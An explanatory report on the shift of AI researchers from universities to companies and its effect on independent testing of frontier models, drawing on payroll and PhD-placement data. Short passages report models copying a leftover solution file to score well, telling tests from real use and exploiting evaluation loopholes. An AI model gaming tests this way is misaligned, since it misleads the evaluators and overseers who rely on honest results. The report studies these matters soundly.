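# The move of AI researchers to industry and the capacity for independent evaluation

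## What independent evaluation requires

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing of AI models by people whom the developer does not employ or direct, and who are free to publish unfavourable results. Customers, insurers and governments want it because otherwise they have only the company's word that a product is safe. Since the early 2010s, many AI researchers have left universities for the companies that build the most capable models, and those companies have bought computing power on a scale that few universities can match. Some economists and computer scientists fear that too few people outside these companies will be able to test the models properly and publish what they find.

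### Training a model and running it

General-purpose AI models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Each model contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Programmers don't set the weights by hand but use training software, which shows the model a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model, study it or alter it. Most leading companies keep their weights secret, but some developers publish theirs, and these models are called open-weight models.

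Training takes an enormous amount of processing power, or compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then use more compute, and a lot of human labour, for post-training, which makes the raw model useful, for instance by rewarding good answers. The data, staff and chips for building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

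Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, costs far less than training one. The weights stay fixed, a user sends in a question, and the model computes an answer. Most evaluation consists of doing this many times and scoring the answers. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making such tests cheaper, gives recent prices for frontier models. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-engineering tasks, costs several hundred dollars. One pass through a related set, SWE-bench Multimodal, costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model. Building a leading system costs roughly 100,000 times more than that, so a university that could never train a frontier model may still be able to test one. Some studies also need training compute, though on a smaller scale, because they involve retraining a model, for example to see whether its safeguards can be removed.

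*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so a system can lose the label without changing. A frontier system is one of these models together with the software through which people use it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combined several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Testers have to distinguish between the two because if a filter in the system blocks a dangerous request, a test through the product records a safe result, even though the model might have answered.

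### Evaluation, audit and the people who do them

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. An audit is a wider check of a developer's claims about a system, and it may cover records and practices as well as the model. For example, if a company states that its model weights are safe from theft, someone has to inspect its security, because questioning the model can't settle whether the claim is true. The auditors Brundage and colleagues envision would also see governance records and information about training, and would interview staff. If an evaluation showed that a model helps with a cyberattack, an auditor could ask whether the company knew this before release and, if so, who approved the release.

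The developer's own staff usually test a model first. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, internal teams first assess what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may come in to confirm the company's claims, add independence or supply expertise it lacks. Internal teams have the best view of the system, but they work for a firm that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework".

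Evaluators outside the developers include private firms and non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. The remaining evaluators are university researchers, who have traditionally published their methods and results openly. Universities also train many of the people whom the companies, non-profits and institutes hire.

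### People, computing, access and independence

Evaluation capacity here means the people, computing, access and independence available for evaluation, relative to what there is to evaluate. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security has drawn up a similar list of scarce resources for evaluators on a tight budget, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises as time, compute, access and expertise. The list omits independence from developers, which a university or a private firm can't take for granted.

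Independent evaluation first requires skilled people, because a badly run test can produce a wrong result that looks conclusive. A trained model often performs well below its best until someone finds the right instructions and settings, a process known as capability elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without good elicitation, testers can seriously misestimate what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it as guidance for outside evaluators. An inexperienced tester might run a hacking test on default settings, see the model fail, and report that it poses no danger, even though a more patient criminal may be able to make it succeed. Testers can also overestimate a model. It may find a solution file left in the test environment and copy it,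 which produces an excellent score, and only someone who reads the transcript will notice the copying.

Evaluators who run short of money for computing usually end up with tests too small to support their conclusions. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper on what AI models cost to use, reports that evaluating GPT-4 alone on ∞Bench, a test of how models handle very long texts, cost the test's developers $5,000. A small academic group with $5,000 could have run that evaluation once, but would have had no money left to repeat it to find out how much of the score was luck, or to test four rival models on the same questions.

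A university team that has only the public version of a model will learn nothing about the developer's non-public systems, however much skill and money it has. Developers may use some systems only inside the company, or may offer selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that lab researchers already work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. Access ranges from querying a finished product to inspecting and modifying the weights, and some tests require the weights.

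Evaluators also need to be able to speak freely. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led an ethics team in its AI research unit, after a disagreement with senior management over a conference paper. The paper set out limitations and risks of large language models, which had become an important part of Google's technical infrastructure. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) opens with the case as an example of how a company laboratory may discourage work that conflicts with its commercial interests. Gebru's paper discussed a class of models rather than evaluating one product, but an employee with bad test results would be in much the same position, and if the employer can stop publication, the public may never learn that anyone ran the test.

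One resource rarely makes up for the lack of another. More chips won't give a researcher access to a model that a company keeps in-house, and a generous access agreement is of little use to a group without the expertise to use it.

### Where the worry came from

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a startup that the University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded the year before with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The three had recently won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics chips, and their result turned much of the field towards this method, known as deep learning. Hinton said he was going to Google to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation" (AFP, *Google buys machine learning startup*, 2013). He did not leave the university outright, and worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023 (University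 of Toronto, *Geoffrey E Hinton*). Still, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 42,000 AI researchers in US employment records, treats the sale as an early signal of a broader shift from universities to firms with large amounts of compute.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, while universities ranked 201st to 300th in the world published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the difference partly to unequal access to computing power, which they called the "compute divide". A few months later, Jurowetzki and colleagues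 produced what they believed was the first comprehensive count of AI researchers moving between universities and industry. They warned that the flow to industry could shrink the pool of talent for public-interest research.

These early papers counted publications, citations and careers, but did not measure anyone's ability to test a model. A university could produce a smaller share of new inventions and still be able to examine other people's. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) argued explicitly that academics with less computing power would also do less of the scrutinising. Chandar and Frazier (September 2026) focus on people, arguing that as the labs draw away professors and students, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

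### The argument in premises

Put together, the worry comes to this:

1. The people able to evaluate frontier systems have moved to the companies that build them.
2. The computing has become concentrated in the same companies.
3. Outside evaluators need both, and they also need access and independence, which the companies can withhold.
4. No other body makes up the loss.

Therefore independent evaluation capacity is falling relative to the need.

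Most of the available statistics count AI researchers, who are not the same group as the people able to evaluate frontier systems. Many AI researchers have never run a serious evaluation, and the best judge of whether a model's chemistry advice is dangerous may be a chemist, who will not appear in a count of AI doctorates. The number of capable evaluators outside industry will fall only if people leave faster than universities train new ones.

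The claim about computing has a similar gap. Even if companies owned nearly all the world's AI chips, outsiders might still have enough for testing. To support the conclusion, the evidence has to show that outsiders have less computing power than an evaluation requires.

Companies have the power to withhold access and independence from evaluators even while they are cooperating, so an evaluator with good access this year may have none next year. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

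A new institute that hires its staff from a university moves evaluation capacity without adding much. A government's confidential test does not replace a professor's published one, even if both are done equally well, because other researchers can't check the confidential one.

The last words of the conclusion, "relative to the need", are easy to skip, and the argument fails without them. Suppose that outside evaluators can manage 20 thorough evaluations a year when there are 20 worth doing. Some years later they can manage 40, but there are now 100 worth doing. Capacity has doubled in absolute terms, and the share of the work that gets done has dropped from all of it to two-fifths. (The numbers are invented; nobody keeps such a count.)

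There are reasons to think the need for evaluation is growing. Developers keep changing their systems after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so each result takes more expert work to interpret. But the work per evaluation can also shrink. Software now grades many answers that people once had to read, and *EarlyEval* describes a way to predict how a test run will end and stop it early to save money. Whether capacity is falling behind depends on how much work evaluation requires and how much evaluators can do, and a count of departing professors measures only part of the second.

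## Where new PhDs and AI researchers work

Statistics on where AI researchers work measure either the stock, which is everyone working in the field in a given year, or the flow, which is the people who join each year, mostly new PhDs. People sometimes quote one as if it were the other, but the two can move in opposite directions. If companies employ two-thirds of all AI researchers and next year's graduates split evenly between companies and universities, the universities' share of the stock will rise a little, though companies will still employ most of the field.

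The best data on where AI researchers work, which cover the United States, show a long shift to industry. The best data on where new PhDs take jobs show a swing back towards universities between 2022 and 2024, which some readers have taken as evidence that the "brain drain" is over.

### The stock of researchers

Earlier studies mostly inferred researchers' employers from the affiliations printed on their papers. This method loses track of people who join a company and stop publishing, the group most important to a study of the move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues used payroll data instead. They took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly papers, and searched US Census Bureau records for people with the same name living within about 50 miles of the institution. This often returned several people, so they checked job records from the states'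 unemployment-insurance systems and kept the person who had worked for that institution within two years of the paper. The procedure matched 63% of author-paper pairs and produced job and pay histories for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published most often in one of seven fields, which include machine learning, computer vision and data science.

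In 2001, 48% of these researchers worked in industry. By 2019 the share was 68%.

The number of AI researchers in academic jobs in the US roughly tripled, from 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 in 2020 and 2021, while the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500. Companies therefore employ a larger share of AI researchers than before, but the claim that researchers have moved to industry is misleading if it suggests that universities have fewer of them than they once had. Some of the academic growth is less impressive than it looks, because the 12,000 are not all professors. Akcigit and colleagues think that doctoral students and adjunct teachers make up a growing part of the academic group, which would help explain why its average pay fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021.

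At the top of the market, however, the gap between industry and academic pay widened. Akcigit and colleagues measured pay at the 99th percentile, where the best-paid 1% begins. In 2015 dollars, an industry researcher at that point earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the figure for academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The annual gap therefore grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the records leave out stock options that employees haven't yet exercised.

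Most researchers face a much smaller pay gap than $1.5 million. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in universities. These gaps are still large, but universities could conceivably close part of them, unlike a gap of $1.5 million.

These data end in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and pay for top researchers has risen a lot since then. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, mention a reported offer from Meta to a single researcher of $250 million over four years. The study also probably undercounts students, since some doctoral stipends never pass through the unemployment-insurance system, which would make the academic share look smaller than it is.

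The definition of "industry" is a bigger problem. Akcigit and colleagues use it for every employer outside colleges, universities and a small category of business and computer training schools. This includes Google, but also hospitals and non-profit evaluators such as METR. If a professor left to join METR, the industry share would rise, and the supply of independent evaluators might well rise too. The 68% is therefore an upper limit on the share working for technology companies, and a looser one on the share working for the few companies that build frontier systems.

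### The flow of new PhDs

Almost everyone who studies where new computing PhDs work relies on the Taulbee Survey, an annual questionnaire in which doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada report, among other things, what their latest PhDs did next. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), charts the answers for graduates who specialised in AI and took jobs in those two countries.

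| New AI PhDs | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering industry | 280 | 288 |
| Entering academia | 79 | 145 |
| Entering government | 3 | 9 |
| Total in the three sectors | 362 | 442 |
| Industry share of the three sectors | 77% | 65% |
| Industry share of all known outcomes | about 71% | 63% |

Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell between 2022 and 2024 because universities nearly doubled their hiring while company hiring stayed about the same.

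Stanford HAI describes these figures inconsistently. In the chapter's opening highlights and on the report's web page, it writes that the share going to industry "has stayed flat". The number stayed flat, but the share fell by 12 percentage points, as Stanford HAI explains a few pages later. In the same highlight, it attributes all of the growth to academia, although universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, industry took eight and government took six. In the main text, it writes that academia's share nearly doubled, but the share rose by about half, from 22% to 33%, while the number of graduates going into academia rose by 84%.

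The 2024 figure appears as both 65% and 63% because the two percentages use different denominators. The 65% is 288 divided by 442, the number of graduates who went into one of the three sectors. The 63% is 288 divided by 459, which includes 17 more graduates: eight who were self-employed, five who were unemployed, and four who had some other outcome. These 17 appear in the full results, which *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) breaks down by specialty. For 2022, the same two methods give 77% and about 71%, a wider difference because roughly twice as many graduates fell outside the three sectors.

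Either method is reasonable, and both give a fall in the industry share between 2022 and 2024, from 77% to 65% with the narrower method and from 71% to 63% with the broader one. Mixing the methods distorts the size of the fall. Combining the broader method's 2022 figure with the narrower method's 2024 figure gives a fall of six points, from 71% to 65%, while the reverse gives a fall of 14 points, from 77% to 63%.

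The apparent trend in industry's share also depends on the starting year. Counting only the three sectors, the share was 67% in 2016 and 69% in 2021. It jumped to 77% in 2022, when companies hired 280 new AI PhDs, up from 195 the year before. Much of the fall since then has reversed that jump, and the 2024 share is close to the 2016 level. The rise in academic hiring depends less on the starting year. In 2024, 145 graduates took university jobs, the most in any year on the chart, which begins in 2010. Before 2023, the number had never passed 84.

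### Whether the brain drain is over

Stanford HAI concludes that the figures challenge the idea of an exodus of experts from academia. As an example of that idea, it links to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), which reported that 70% of AI-relevant PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023, far more than two decades earlier. Stanford HAI's own chart gives nearly the same figure for that year, 72%. The two accounts differ because Fortune was describing a high share, while Stanford HAI was describing a recent fall from a higher one.

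The first jobs of new PhDs can show that universities are recruiting better, but not whether the professors and postdocs already there are leaving. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers left academia at a rising rate through the 2010s. A university that hires three new PhDs and loses three senior professors has the same headcount as before but much less experience.

Industry's share of new PhDs in 2024 (65%) was close to its share of all US AI researchers in 2019 (68%). The comparison is rough because the two sources define an AI researcher differently, but it suggests that more graduating classes like that of 2024 would barely change the balance between the sectors. The balance would shift back towards universities only if the academic share of new PhDs rose well above a third and stayed there.

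Many of the new academic jobs are also temporary. Of the 145 in Siek and Batten's breakdown, 62 were postdocs, fixed-term research posts that usually last a few years. Only 38 were on the tenure track, the route to a permanent professorship. Another 21 were other research posts, 15 were teaching posts, and nine were in other computing departments. In the same year, 213 new AI PhDs took research jobs in industry, between five and six for every one who took a tenure-track job.

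This hardly affects evaluation capacity today, because a postdoc can test a model as well as a professor can and may have more time to do it. It is less clear where the 62 will be in three or four years. If most of them find faculty jobs, the swing of 2022 to 2024 will have added to the permanent academic workforce, but if most go to companies when their contracts end, it will only have delayed the move to industry.

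The signs for faculty jobs are mixed. In computing departments that report consistently, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and the number of full professors by 5.4%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The number of computer science doctorates in the departments it tracks reached a record in the same year. But departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year. These figures cover all of computing, and the faculty job market may be better in AI than in other areas.

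Part of the swing might also come from changes in which departments answered the survey. The number responding fell from 182 in 2022 to 157, or half of those invited, in 2024. The Computing Research Association warns that such changes could account for a measurable part of an apparent trend, because larger and more research-intensive departments may report more reliably than others. If industry had kept its 77% share in 2024, it would have hired about 54 more new AI PhDs than it did, a difference small enough that a few large departments joining or leaving the survey could change it noticeably.

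For its newest survey, the association examined 63 departments that had supplied doctoral data every year since 2020. Industry's share of US doctorates from these departments, across all computing subjects, fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024. Because the same departments answered each year, the shift towards universities was probably real.

Industry also regained most of its lost share within a year. In Computing Research Association figures for the class of 2025, one year after the last class in Stanford HAI's chart, industry's share was back up to 61.4% and academia's was 33.1%, down from 40.1%. These figures cover all of computing, and AI graduates may have behaved differently. But AI is the largest specialty, and it would be surprising if its graduates had kept moving towards universities while the field as a whole moved back to industry. On present evidence, the class of 2024 looks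 more like an exception than the start of a trend.

None of these counts includes students who leave before they finish. The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, had to consider both prospective doctoral students' qualifications and how likely each was to leave early for a company job. One professor's experience doesn't establish how common such departures are, but if they became common, the share of new PhDs entering academia in the Taulbee figures could hold steady while companies took more of the people who had started a doctorate.

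### Which researchers leave

Averages can also hide a loss of the most influential people. Sanders and Schneier cite a finding that young, highly cited AI researchers were 100 times more likely than certain older colleagues to move to industry in the following year. The figure comes from a statistical model that drew on nearly seven million papers, published in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the group's 2021 count of researchers changing sector.

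The comparison is between researchers about five years into their careers whose work is among the most cited and researchers ten years in with an average number of citations. The groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the figure doesn't mean that being highly cited makes someone 100 times more likely to leave. It also doesn't show how many leave. The ratio would be 100 if 10% of the first group and 0.1% of the second moved each year, or if the rates were 1% and 0.01%. Universities would lose most of the first group within a decade at the higher rates, but only about a tenth at the lower ones.

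The direction of the finding is more certain than its size. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, reached a similar conclusion by another method, using data on 150,000 computer scientists. They compared researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. Because the two groups were alike beforehand, publication itself probably caused the increase, perhaps by showing employers whom to approach. The effect was stronger for men. Women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track post after a publication.

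Companies recruit disproportionately from researchers whose work has gone well, and a headcount of departures doesn't capture this. It is less clear how much this harms evaluation. Citation counts reflect influence, and many of the most cited AI papers are about building better models, so the counts don't measure skill at testing them. But highly cited researchers also attract grants and students, and those who leave academia at 32 will not train the next decade's evaluators.

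### The missing count of evaluators

None of these sources counts the people who work on evaluation. Siek and Batten sort new PhDs into 19 named specialties, which include neither evaluation nor AI safety. Akcigit and colleagues classify researchers into seven fields by the subject of their papers, but these fields don't separate people who test models from people who build them. A doctoral student who designed tests for language models and a classmate who made models faster would probably both appear in these datasets simply as AI researchers.

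Evaluators' employers also fit the categories badly. The Taulbee Survey has no heading for non-profits, so a department whose graduate joined METR would have to choose between "industry" and "other". Stanford HAI's chart covers only jobs in the United States and Canada, so it would omit a graduate who moved to London to work at the UK AI Security Institute. The government row counts nine new AI PhDs from the responding departments in 2024, across every agency in both countries, so the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can have hired at most nine people straight from an AI doctorate at those departments that year.

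Some of the most useful evaluators may have PhDs in specialties other than AI. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether someone can trick it into ignoring its safeguards, requires people trained in security, which the Taulbee Survey lists separately from AI. In 2024, 87 new security PhDs stayed in the United States and Canada, with 46 going into industry and 35 into universities. Of the 35, 20 were on the tenure track, which is nearly a quarter of the 87 security graduates, compared with 8% of those in AI. Universities seem to be replenishing their expertise in this kind of testing faster than the figures for AI alone would suggest.

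## Professors who join AI companies, and what they publish afterwards

Companies recruit professors as well as new PhDs. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin made the best-known count of professors leaving. They found 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 left to found start-ups. An average of about 14 departures a year is small for North America, but each of those professors would have gone on to teach many students.

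### How often academics leave

Akcigit and colleagues had payroll records, so they could follow far more people. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to a job outside universities each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. That year, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over.

These numbers seem to conflict with Gofman and Jin's. The payroll data contain about 12,000 academics at the end of the period, and 3.4% of 12,000 is roughly 400 people a year, nearly 30 times Gofman and Jin's figure of 14. The two studies cover different years, but the gap is probably mainly due to how they define a researcher. Akcigit and colleagues include anyone who has published a paper, so they count a doctoral student who publishes one, graduates and takes a job at Google as leaving academia, just as they count a professor who resigns.

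Together, the three rates for 2021 imply that about four-fifths of the people who left were under 40. The rate for researchers over 40 is a better guide to professors, but still a rough one, since it includes adjunct teachers, and people over 45 who left academia often went into health care rather than technology. This rate rose only from 0.8% around 2010 to 1.1% in 2021. A department with 50 researchers over 40 would lose one every two and a half years at the old rate and one slightly more often than every two years at the new rate.

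Akcigit and colleagues define an incumbent as a firm that is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees. After 2017, the share of researchers under 40 leaving for incumbents each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. They connect the change with the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that gave an advantage to firms with a lot of data and computing power. Part of the rise may instead come from the definition of an incumbent. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have become an incumbent in 2018, at about the time the share began to rise. OpenAI and Anthropic are still too young to qualify.

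About 70% of the researchers remained in industry over the five years after leaving academia. Most of the other 30% presumably returned to a university, although some may have moved abroad and dropped out of the US records. A few may have been doctoral students on long internships who never meant to stay in industry.

### The departures of 2026

The payroll data stop in 2021, and the main evidence for later years is journalists' lists of names. The Atlantic roughly counted at least 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿). The magazine also counted at least 22 professors who had joined AI companies in 2026, most of them on two-year leave. That is more than Gofman and Jin's average of 14 a year, but the comparison is loose because they counted only AI faculty, and AI companies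 now also hire mathematicians, physicists, economists and philosophers.

Some of the professors who join AI companies come from business schools. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, has said she worries about losing faculty to frontier labs. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) names two of the school's professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, who are away this year. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

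In July, The Information compiled its own list of professors joining AI companies, which Zhang (张) summarises in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on academic leave in March. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer science professor, told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply this year and that the knock-on effects were more serious than most people realised.

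Dawn Song's move to Meta was probably the most important of the summer for independent evaluation. Song, a Berkeley professor and one of the world's most cited researchers in computer security, became a vice president for AI research there in June. Earlier that month, her centre at Berkeley had introduced Agents' Last Exam, a test of how well AI agents perform, according to Chow (2026) in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*. Her team had already run it on frontier systems from several developers, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, according to Jiqizhixin (机器之心) in *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. Song had also founded Virtue AI, a company that automatically attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses and sells guardrails for them. Her co-founders Li and Koyejo, who are also professors with expertise in testing agents, joined Meta at about the same time, along with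 other members of the team.

The arrangement between Meta and Virtue AI lasted about three months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported the split on 2 October and quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned." A July list of professors who have joined companies can therefore be out of date by October. Journalists are much more likely to report that a professor has joined a company than that one has returned to teaching.

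### Why a leave is not a resignation

Jelani Nelson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is working at Anthropic on industrial leave, so he keeps his university post and can return without applying for a job. Until he returned, a professor in his position would count as having left academia in payroll records like those Akcigit and colleagues used, because his main employer would be a company.

A professor's leave may hurt the department as much as a resignation while it lasts. The professor isn't teaching or taking on new students, and the university usually can't hire a permanent replacement because the post isn't vacant.

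Some professors who took leave to join AI companies have returned to their universities, while others have stayed in industry. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud, returned in 2018, and helped found the institute that now publishes the AI Index. Ben Levinstein, a tenured philosopher at the University of Illinois, went on leave to Anthropic and then decided to stay, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (March 2026).

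If most professors follow Li's example and return from leave, universities could benefit. Gonzalez describes a cycle in which academics learn things in industry that they could not have learned on campus, then bring them back to the classroom. But he doubts that the cycle will continue. According to Zhang, Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who have gone to AI labs on leave to stay in industry. He says he would find it very hard to give up a company's research resources and return to working with graduate students who have hardly any.

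The 70% figure seems to offer Gonzalez weak support. Most of the people it covers were under 40, and many had no university post waiting for them. A tenured professor on leave has a secure job to go back to, which makes returning easier. But the gaps between industry and universities in top pay and computing have widened, so returning also means giving up more than it used to. Until the two-year leaves that began in 2026 end in 2028, his forecast is an informed guess from someone who knows many of the people involved.

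Joint appointments are an older arrangement that causes less disruption. Before ChatGPT, according to Fortune, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so they could go on teaching and supervising. Professors disagree about whether such appointments have become rarer. Some told Fortune that nothing had changed, while Bari, at New York University, said that they had declined. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true shares are probably higher, because consulting fees don't appear in the payroll records. But the data end before the hiring boom that Bari was talking about, so they don't show whether joint appointments have become rarer since.

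### How a move changes a researcher's output

It would be easy to compare the papers of people who went to industry with the papers of people who stayed put, but the result would be hard to interpret. People who change jobs differ from people who don't. They may be more ambitious, or have just finished a big project, and either could affect how much they publish. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared two groups of people who had all changed jobs. Their method went as follows:

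1. They looked for AI researchers who had worked in universities for at least four years and whose main employer then changed, at some point between 2004 and 2018.
2. They put the people who moved to industry in one group and the people who moved to another academic job in the other. Everyone had to stay in the new sector for four years, counting the year of the move.
3. They discarded the year just before the move, because people who are looking for a job may not be working normally. The year before that became the baseline.
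4. They tracked each person's papers and patents for three years on either side of the move, and compared people of the same age, in the same field and in the same year.
5. They subtracted the change in the academic group from the change in the industry group.

The last step makes this a difference-in-differences study. If industry movers published 60% fewer papers after their move and university movers published 10% fewer, only the extra drop among industry movers would count as an effect of industry, because disruptions such as moving house and setting up a new office would account for some of the drop in both groups.

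| Years after the move | Number of papers | Chance of publishing at least one paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25% | −13 percentage points |
| 1 | −49% | −29 percentage points |
| 2 | −59% | −29 percentage points |
| 3 | −64% | −30 percentage points |

The decline takes time, probably because papers in the first year or so report work the researcher did at the university. The chance of publishing anything levels off after a year, but the number of papers keeps falling, so even the researchers who still publish must be publishing less. The number may have kept falling after the third year, when the study ends.

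In the baseline year, before moving, 65% of the researchers who moved to industry published something. A drop of 30 percentage points would leave about 35%, which is a reduction of nearly half from that baseline, although Akcigit and colleagues describe it as one-third.

Patents rose by 530% by the third year, but from a low base, because academics hardly patent at all. The industry group averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents in the baseline year. At those averages, the two percentage changes imply about 0.75 papers and 0.38 patents a year, so a typical mover publishes about four fewer papers every three years and gains about one patent. The patent estimate is also very uncertain. Given its standard error, the true change could plausibly be anything from a doubling to an eighteenfold increase, whereas the fall in papers is almost certainly between 57% and 71%.

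The move to a company probably caused a good part of the fall in publishing, because the effect is large and appears soon after the move. Some people may go to industry because they are tired of writing papers, and would have published less anyway. In the baseline year, people who later moved between universities published 3.39 papers, against 2.09 for those who later moved to industry. But this gap was not noticeably growing or shrinking in the years before the move, which counts against the idea that the industry group was already giving up on research. That comparison would not detect students who decided at graduation to stop publishing.

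The requirement in the second step excludes a professor who spends two years at a company and then returns to campus, so the 64% is weak evidence about people on two-year leave in 2026 unless they stay at the company. Their publication rate might fall and then recover.

For people who do stay, the fall could be larger today. The study covers moves up to 2018, when Google in particular published a great deal of research. The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier companies had since cut back on publishing as they competed with one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose what software and computing power they used to train their models, or how large the training datasets were.

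Changes across the field fit the same pattern. Between 2001 and 2019, industry's share of US AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, but its share of AI papers rose by only five, from 27% to 32%. Its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

In a 2021 paper, Jurowetzki and colleagues estimated what would have happened to researchers who moved to industry if they had stayed in academia. They matched each researcher who moved with a similar one who had not, based on field, gender, number of papers, citations and length of career in the data. They gave the one who stayed an artificial moving date at the same point in their career, then compared citations before and after. The researchers who went to industry became more influential at first, but this advantage declined the longer they stayed there. Jurowetzki and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that AI knowledge was becoming private.

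The result is weaker evidence than that of Akcigit and colleagues in one respect, because Jurowetzki and colleagues relied on the affiliations printed on papers and so lost track of anyone who stopped publishing. But it suggests something that a count of papers can't show, which is that a researcher at a company may for a while have more influence on the field with fewer papers, perhaps because of the company's name and computing power. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the group's 2025 follow-up found that scholars who move to industry produce less novel work.

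### Whether fewer papers mean less scrutiny

Akcigit and colleagues list independent evaluation, peer review, replication and benchmarking among the services that universities provide. They worry that independent scrutiny will suffer as researchers leave. However, they measured papers and patents, and inferring a loss of scrutiny from those measures takes several more steps.

Most AI papers are not evaluations. Before he went to DeepMind, Jain worked on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for small open-source models. If he had stayed in Los Angeles and written several more papers on it, the public would probably have learned no more about the safety of frontier systems. Song's team, by contrast, was testing frontier agents a few weeks before she joined Meta. A study of papers would count Jain's and Song's equally. The loss of scrutiny could be far smaller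 than 64% if most researchers who leave resemble Jain, but severe in a small specialty if a few people like Song leave at once.

A researcher who joins a company may also do more useful safety work there than at a university. Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor, went to DeepMind because she needed the data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, according to ifanr. Company staff can test a model before release and get a flaw fixed before it harms anyone, while a professor's paper on the same flaw might come out a year after release.

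Testing done inside a company is not independent, because the company decides whether to publish the results. When researchers like Dragan or Song join a company, its models may become safer while outsiders become less able to check that they are.

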